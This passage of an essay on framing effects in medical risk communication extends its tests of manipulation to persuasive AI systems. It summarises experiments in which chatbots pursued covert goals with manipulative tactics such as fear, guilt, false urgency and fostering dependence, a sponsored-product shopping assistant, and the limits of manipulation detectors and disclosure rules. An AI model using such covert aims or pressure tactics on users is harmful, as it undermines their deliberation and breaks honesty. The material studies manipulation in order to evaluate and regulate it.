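The simplest remedy for framing is to use both wordings. Medical Xpress' *Behavior of people faced with health-care choices* (2011) quotes the Cochrane reviewers, who think a balanced presentation is probably the safest approach when there is no evidence that one frame is better.

Experiments suggest that people who see both wordings tend to respond like those who see only the positive one. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which people who read only the negative wording found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than did those who read the positive wording or both.

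The survival figure may still have more influence than the mortality figure when both are shown. Alternatively, the mortality figure alone may cause most of the distortion, and adding the survival figure corrects it. If the second interpretation is right, a surgeon who says only "90% survive" leaves her patient closer to the choice he would make with full information than a colleague who says only "10% die". These results don't show which interpretation is right, because neither treatment is right for everybody.

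Critics also object that one figure has to come first, and the order may influence the patient. A hospital could print half its leaflets in each order so that it doesn't push all its patients in the same direction, but the order could still influence each of them. Still, a patient who has both figures can see that the risk can be stated in two ways, and can ask which one is affecting her. The influence is then no longer hidden from her, even if she makes the same choice she would have made with one figure.

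### Looking for a neutral format

Tversky and Kahneman point out that framing effects would vanish if people converted every description into one standard form. A health service could do this for them by requiring all its surgeons to report survival rates. Patients would then get the same wording whoever treated them and could compare treatments fairly, but the service would still have picked a frame.

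Pictures can also frame a choice. The review of communication methods describes a study that compared two diagrams about cancer treatment. One showed only how many people would survive, and the other also showed how many would die and from what causes. People who saw the survival-only diagram were less likely to prefer adding chemotherapy to hormonal therapy.

A format can still remove misunderstandings, as Macchi and Zulato's did by listing new deaths separately. A surgeon doesn't need a perfectly neutral format to improve on one that makes patients count the same deaths twice.

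Educating the listener helps less. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that training partly reduced several framing effects among medical students and young doctors in Argentina. The effect of describing a single quantity positively or negatively, as in "90% survive", was among the hardest to remove. If a statistics course helps doctors so little, a short warning before an operation is unlikely to help a frightened patient much.

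### Choosing the frame that helps

If no wording is neutral, perhaps the surgeon should use the one that is best for her patient. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that if she must manipulate him either way, the wrongness of manipulation gives her no reason to prefer either wording, so she should steer him towards his own good. The paper defines this as the medical option that best achieves what he wants.

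Parmer describes a surgeon in a good position to make this argument. Her patient has a growth in his throat and will need a feeding tube for a long time after the operation. She suspects he will give the tube too much weight in his decision. She tells him all about the tube, but considers saying that four in five patients are free of cancer for at least five years, rather than that one in five still has it.

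Even here, the favourable wording leaves his exaggerated dread of the tube in place and offsets it by exaggerating the benefit. He may reach the right decision, but he will overestimate both how bad the tube would be and how much he stands to gain, and he may be badly prepared if the cancer returns. The surgeon could address his fear directly by letting him talk to someone who has lived with a tube.

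She also has to be sure that his reluctance is a bias and doesn't reflect his aims. In the lung-cancer example, a patient who mainly wants to see his daughter marry in eleven months has a good reason to choose radiation, since 77 people in 100 are alive a year after it, compared with 68 after surgery. The survival wording would push him toward surgery. A surgeon who knows his aims well enough to choose a frame for him can usually explain which treatment suits those aims.

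### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose that 2 in 1,000 people get a disease over ten years, and that a drug reduces this to 1 in 1,000. The drug's maker can say that it lowers the risk by 50%, which is the relative reduction. A doctor can say that it prevents 1 case per 1,000 people, which is the absolute reduction.

| | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Relative reduction | Fewer cases per 1,000 | People who must take it to prevent one case |
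|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Common disease | 200 in 1,000 | 100 in 1,000 | 50% | 100 | 10 |

"50% lower risk" can describe two drugs equally well even when one prevents a hundred times as many cases as the other. "1 fewer case per 1,000" is also incomplete, since it would be true of a fall from 500 cases to 499. A patient who hears "90% survive" can work out that 10% die, but can't convert either of the drug statements into the other without knowing the original risk. Someone who gives only one of them is therefore leaving out a fact as well as choosing a wording.

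A patient who hears only "50% lower risk" cannot deliberate well, because she cannot compare the drug's benefit with its harm. If the drug prevents 1 case in 1,000 and 5 people in 1,000 have a serious side effect, she needs both of those numbers, so the absolute figure usually helps her more. But the relative figure can also be useful. If her family history raises her own risk to 40 in 1,000, and the drug halves the risk for people like her too, it would prevent 20 cases per 1,000, and "1 fewer case" would badly understate how much it could help her.

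Either statement can be used honestly or dishonestly. A manufacturer that advertises "50% lower risk" because the absolute figure wouldn't impress customers is hiding something relevant. An insurer that doesn't want to pay for the drug is doing the same if it mentions only the "1 fewer case" in the hope that nobody notices the risk has halved.

A doctor who sincerely believes in the drug is a harder case. She may leave out the absolute figure because she thinks her patient would wrongly dismiss so small a number. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. The persuader believes her conclusion and offers true reasons for it, but deliberately withholds a true fact that she expects the listener to count against it, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey thinks this generally wrongs the listener, partly because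 it would not work if he understood what she was doing. Merely emphasising the points one thinks most important is not rational manipulation, and a speaker who is short of time may leave things out. Lack of time is a weak excuse here, because the missing figures fit in one sentence.

Breakey's condition about expectations also explains why the same words can be worse from a doctor than from a sales representative, whom people expect to present only one side.

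Both statements do badly on visibility. An alert patient who hears "50% lower" may ask "50% of what?", but she cannot work out the answer on her own. Someone who hears "1 fewer case per 1,000" is less likely to ask anything, because the statement sounds complete. The influence is especially hard to notice when a leaflet mixes the two, saying that a drug "halves the risk" of a disease but causes side effects in "only 5 people in 1,000". The benefit looks large and the harm small, although five times as many people suffer the harm as gain the benefit.

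The doctor can avoid all this by giving every figure for the same 1,000 people. Without the drug, 2 of them get the disease over ten years. With the drug, 1 gets it and 5 have a serious side effect.

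## Applying the tests to persuasive AI systems

A drug leaflet gives every reader the same wording, and an employer's form gives every recruit the same default. Software that talks to people or recommends things to them can vary the wording and the default for each person. A chatbot can tell one patient how many people survive an operation and tell another how many die, and a video site can queue up a different next video for each viewer. If the first attempt to persuade someone fails, the software can adapt the next one to the person's reply.

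Unlike a letter sent to thousands, a chatbot with enough information about each patient could help him by choosing the wording that corrects his own error. It could also use that information to produce whatever wording gets him to buy something. Evidence on how much tailoring adds to persuasion is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another, by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which personalisation had only small effects. The paper suggests that the researchers in the two studies may have meant different things by personalisation.

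The software may also have no intentions. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk note that we can at least understand and judge Iago's cunning once Emilia exposes him, but online it is often unclear who, if anyone, has manipulated us. In one chapter of their book, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt treat manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent effect, more like collective action than anything one person intended. In another, Pepp and colleagues suggest that we might talk as if machines manipulated us even if they don't literally do so. That is enough for most practical purposes, since a judge can find out what an influence does and who should answer for it without deciding whether software has a mind.

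A system without intentions can still have an aim, in the sense that people adjusted it until it produced a certain result. The aim may come from training, since developers often train chatbots to produce replies that people prefer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can inadvertently reward flattery and agreement. The aim may also come from the deployer, the company that builds a model into its own product and can add instructions that users never see.

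### What each test has to ask

We can judge whether an employer's form leaves recruits worse placed to deliberate by reading the form. A chatbot has no single script, so we need to examine records of real conversations or run the system many times with simulated users. Simulation can mislead, because Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative wording more often in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real people. The most useful baseline is what the same system would have produced for the same user without the deployer's instruction, or without the information it holds about her.

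Average effects are also less informative for a chatbot than for a letter or a form. Suppose an investment chatbot moves half its users 10 points towards risky funds and the other half 10 points towards safe ones, depending on which fund pays more commission that day. The average change is zero, even though the chatbot has moved every user. A chatbot can also build up pressure in a way a leaflet cannot, because it can answer every objection with a new argument. A tired user may give in because she has run out of replies.

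The test of the influencer's reasons needs more revision. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, accepts that accounts of manipulation based on an intention to trick people work well when a fraudster uses AI to write scam messages. They work less well for software that tests versions of a web page and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The shop's owner may never look at the winning page, which may hide the cancel button. He did not intend to trick anyone, but Klenk thinks he may still act manipulatively.

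Klenk views manipulation as influence that disregards showing people reasons, and he applies this view to software by asking what an output is for. If a video site's "watch next" suggestion exists to keep people watching, and showing them a reason to watch isn't part of its function, the suggestion is manipulative on this view. This test doesn't require finding an intention, but it may cover too much. A language model learns to continue text, not to show anyone reasons, and Klenk admits that all generative AI could count as manipulative.

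One proposed test compares what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. Since there are many good ways to explain something, a difference in wording is weak evidence of manipulation. The evidence is stronger if the system would have recommended another product or mentioned a fact that it left out.

Once a judge knows what the system selects for, the requirement of honest reasons applies again to people, including those who chose the training objective, wrote the deployer's instructions, or saw the results and left the system running. Perhaps none of them wanted users to feel ashamed or hurried, but a firm that has read the complaints and changed nothing can no longer call the effect an accident. These people can be hard to identify. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes systems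 that combine a model, software that coordinates its steps, search tools and outside services, often maintained by different parties. A supervisor may see only the final output, while another company holds the records that explain it.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that well-meant influence can still use manipulative means. In Klenk's example, a digital health assistant looks through a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Its designers may sincerely want him to eat better, but if they chose shame because it changes what people order, they need a further justification, such as the user's informed consent to being shamed.

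Visibility is also harder to judge. A diner can compare her cafeteria's shelves with those next door, but a chatbot's user sees only her own conversation, so even a watchful user can't tell that another customer who asked the same question got a different answer. Anyone judging the system should therefore ask whether outsiders can run it often enough to detect such differences, as well as what the user could have recognised before she acted. Klenk adds a moral objection to leaving detection to users, because doing so shifts the burden of preventing manipulation from the people responsible to their victims.

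### A shopping assistant that selects what sellers pay for

Suppose a woman asks a shop's AI assistant for a quiet vacuum cleaner under £200. The shop's software scores each product by how well it fits her request, then adds two points for every pound the seller pays the shop to promote it.

| | Cleaner A | Cleaner B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £180 | £140 |
| Fit with her request, out of 100 | 80 | 88 |
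| Seller's fee | £6 | £0 |
| Final score | 92 | 88 |

The assistant puts A in her basket. She mentioned in an earlier chat that her baby has a cough, so the assistant tells her that A's filter traps fine dust, "which matters with a baby at home". The claim is true, but B has the same filter.

The customer is better placed to choose than before she asked, because she now knows of one suitable cleaner. But she is worse placed than she would have been without the fee, because the same assistant would then have shown her B, which fits her request better and costs £40 less. The remark about the baby makes this harder to discover, since it draws her attention away from the price and towards a feature that both cleaners share. She can empty the basket with one click, but nothing gives her a reason to. She is also worse placed by the duty-based baseline, because an assistant that offers to find the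 right product for her owes her an honest search.

The shop can measure how often fees change which product its AI selects. It could rerun 1,000 past requests with every fee set to zero. If the selected product changes in 300 of them, the fees decided what those customers saw. The other 700 customers got the product they would have got anyway, so the fees did not worsen their choice, though nobody told them about the fees.

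The language model that wrote the sentence about the filter may have had no information about the fee. The ranking software picked A and the model described it accurately, so we would find no lie in the conversation and no deceitful intention behind it. The person to ask is whoever set the rate of two points per pound. The shop implies a recommendation by putting A in the basket, as the airline did by ticking the insurance box, but nobody at the shop thinks that a seller's payment is a reason for this customer to buy. The manager might say that the fees only fund the service. Running the requests again without the fees would show whether that is true.

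The customer can see the cleaner in her basket but not how it got there. To explain this honestly, the shop would have to tell her that the seller paid £6 and that B suits her better for less money. Few people would buy A after reading that, so under the hypothetical disclosure test the arrangement is strongly manipulative. Labelling A "sponsored" would help, but she would still not know that B would otherwise have come first. The shop could solve the problem by ranking products on fit alone, or by leaving the basket empty and showing both cleaners with their prices and fees.

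### Measuring manipulation in conversation

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published the largest of these experiments in March 2026. They use "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing beliefs or behaviour, and define manipulation as the kind that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. In their view, manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's deliberation, and may also do "outcome harm" if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The word "deliberately" is awkward to apply to software, but this matters little in the experiments, because the researchers counted manipulative wording regardless of what produced it.

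The team ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each study concerned public policy, investment or health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three groups:

- One group talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
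- Another talked to a model that had the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The third turned over cards with written arguments that favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

Participants then had a chance to act. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask for advice or trade their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

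The table shows where the researchers found a significant difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held an existing or neutral opinion more strongly in the direction of the goal | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards, with the group whose model had manipulative instructions highest | The AI group without manipulative instructions below the cards |
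| Changed sides | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | The group whose model had manipulative instructions above the other two |
| Took a step that cost nothing | Both AI groups above the cards | None | None |
| Gave up or staked money | None | Both AI groups above the cards | None |

The researchers also used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the model without them. Even at the lower rate, many conversations may have included a cue, because each had at least five exchanges. If cues turned up independently in each reply, about 37% of five-reply conversations with the second model would contain at least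 one.

Using more cues did not reliably increase influence. In the policy studies, the model with manipulative instructions used cues over three times as often as the other model but was no more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change toward the goal, while maligning other groups was correlated with more. These correlations do not show that the cues caused the differences, since a model might use guilt mainly with people who are already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of cues they tested.

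Counting cues also fails to detect a covert goal. More than 90% of replies from the model without manipulative instructions contained none of the eight cues, but participants did not know the aim of any of these conversations. The conversations were open to objection from the start under the visibility test, and probably under the test of the deployer's reasons.

Counting how many people changed sides includes a move from 49 to 51 but misses a drop from 95 to 55. Because the cards were one-sided, the study compares a biased conversation with biased reading and doesn't show how either compares with balanced information. The results in health may be weak partly because the cards, which presented reviews from supposed focus groups, were unusually persuasive.

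Results also differed between countries on every measure. Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit themselves in the health and policy studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinion. A developer that tests its model only on British and American users would learn little about how it affects people in India.

### Why successful persuasion is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Hackenburg and colleagues, and by Schoenegger and colleagues (2026), in which conversational AI models could be more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant may change her mind in response to a manipulative cue, a good argument or both.

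Hackenburg and colleagues found that the replies' persuasive power came mainly from how rich in facts they were. If the facts are true and relevant, a listener who changes her mind may be better able to deliberate than before. Something similar may have happened in the investment studies, where Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model could have helped people understand the technical details.

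Suppose one chatbot explains a housing policy accurately and changes the minds of 30 in 100 voters, while another frightens voters with an invented crime wave and changes the minds of 20 in 100. Ranking the chatbots by how many minds they changed would make the honest one look more dangerous. The second chatbot also tried to manipulate the 80 voters who resisted it, but a measure of changed opinions would not count those attempts.

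A model can cite many facts and still manipulate people by choosing only those that favour one side, which Breakey calls rational manipulation. To detect this, researchers would need to test what people know after the conversation. If voters can state a policy's main drawbacks as well as its benefits, the chatbot has probably helped them. If they are more confident but cannot name any argument against the policy, there is reason to suspect manipulation.

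### Hidden aims in everyday advice

People ask chatbots for advice more often than for a debate. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,035 people in Britain and the United States who each chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Each participant rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The statement for the investing question was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

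The researchers assigned participants to six groups. In four of them, the model had a hidden aim and could use manipulative tactics. These four groups differed in whether the aim was harmful, such as making a lonely person depend on the chatbot, or beneficial, and in whether the model used a profile of the participant's personality and values. In the other two groups, the model had no hidden aim.

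Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average. That figure covers all six groups, including those without a hidden aim, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. A better indication is that harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. The researchers took the second rating straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

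They then ran existing detectors of manipulative or unethical language on the conversations. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, at just 0.14. Klenk had given a reason to expect such difficulty, which is that the words alone don't show whether a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" is part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Shen and colleagues add that detecting a tactic is a different task from predicting its effect, so a detector that predicts belief change poorly may still be good at detecting tactics.

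Asking language models to predict each person's final rating worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. The best model was still wrong by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 points for simply assuming that nobody would change. A regulator could not use predictions this rough to decide whether a particular conversation had distorted someone's judgement.

### What "this is an AI" leaves out

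Shen and colleagues told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI system. The harmful aims still had an effect, which is unsurprising because the label gave participants no information about what the system was trying to achieve or how. Similarly, if the shop printed "this is an AI" above every message, the vacuum-cleaner customer would still not know about the £6 fee or why the assistant mentioned her baby.

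The label corrects the mistaken belief that a sympathetic stranger is writing the messages. Someone who believes this may trust the messages for that reason, and has a right to know that no such person exists. But most users of a shopping assistant already know that it is software. Klenk argues that generative AI invites people to experience its output as if it came from someone with intentions, whether or not they believe it does. If so, a reminder that the assistant is software may do little to make them more careful.

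Smith and colleagues tested a much more detailed disclosure with 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen labeled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic, how it might be affecting them, and the aim it might serve.

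People who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those who did not. They also rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable.

Disclosed defaults, by contrast, usually keep much of their effect. One possible explanation is that Smith and colleagues' notice warned people of manipulation and named a harmful aim, whereas many disclosures about defaults neutrally describe a ticked box. Another is that participants guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Because every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, the results don't show whether such warnings would make people reject good advice from an honest chatbot.

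The disclosures were accurate because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and they took the labels from that plan. An outsider would have to label the replies from the text alone. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against their labels.

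A warning tool that works from the text alone is therefore a poor way to protect users at present. Those who already have the information should have to disclose it. The vacuum cleaner shop, for example, has the fee in its accounts, so it does not need software to detect its own hidden aim.

### Two rules in use

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. The prohibition depends on whether a technique has the objective or effect of impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which makes it close to the test of deliberative position. However, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, it applies only if the practice also causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

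The shopping assistant would probably fall outside the ban. It impairs the customer's decision, but she loses only £40 and gets a working vacuum cleaner. If a million customers each lost £40, a regulator might argue that the £40 million total harms them significantly as a group, but each person's loss would still be small. The harm condition keeps the ban from covering every pushy sales message, but it also allows an AI system to manipulate people without breaking the rule. A company's compliance therefore doesn't show that its product is free of manipulation.

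The condition is also difficult to check before a product's release. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, which is why theirs put only small bonuses at stake. Their results can show that a model uses manipulative tactics and changes what people do, but it would take further argument to conclude that the model could cause a serious loss, such as the loss of a pension.

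Some developers' published rules for their models instead include a disclosure criterion. Roughly, a model should not influence a user in ways it could not openly disclose to her. This criterion resembles the hypothetical disclosure test, and it applies however small the harm. A shopping assistant that could not admit why it had selected cleaner A would fail to meet it.

But if the model only has to be able to disclose its influence, the rule is closer to the publicity principle, and a chatbot that says "I will keep asking until you invest" could pass. The hypothetical disclosure test would count against this chatbot, because its persistence gives the user no reason to invest.

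The criterion also assumes that the model has accurate information about its own influence. The assistant that recommended cleaner A might truthfully report that it was asked to describe a vacuum cleaner and did so. The fee affected the ranking software, which a rule about the model's conduct does not cover. If the cause lies in training, the model may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it generated the reply. Jenkins and colleagues argue more generally that explanations are useful for legal oversight only if they accurately reflect how the system behaved.

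The two rules can give opposite results, as these invented cases show.

| Case | AI Act rule | Disclosure criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The shopping assistant selects a dearer product because the seller paid. | Probably allows it, because each loss is small | Forbids it, if the criterion covers the ranking as well as the model's words |
| A chatbot openly badgers an exhausted patient until she stops taking a medicine she needs. | Probably forbids it, because her decision is impaired and the harm is serious | May allow it, because nothing is hidden |
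| A companion app learns that sad farewells keep lonely users talking, and nobody at the firm has noticed. | Forbids it only if significant harm is likely | Hard to apply, because nobody has an explanation to disclose |

Neither rule requires the companion app's firm to look for this pattern. The firm could check for it by regularly comparing the replies that keep people talking with those that users still value a week later. If sad farewells keep people talking but few users value them a week later, the firm must either justify this influence to its users or remove it.
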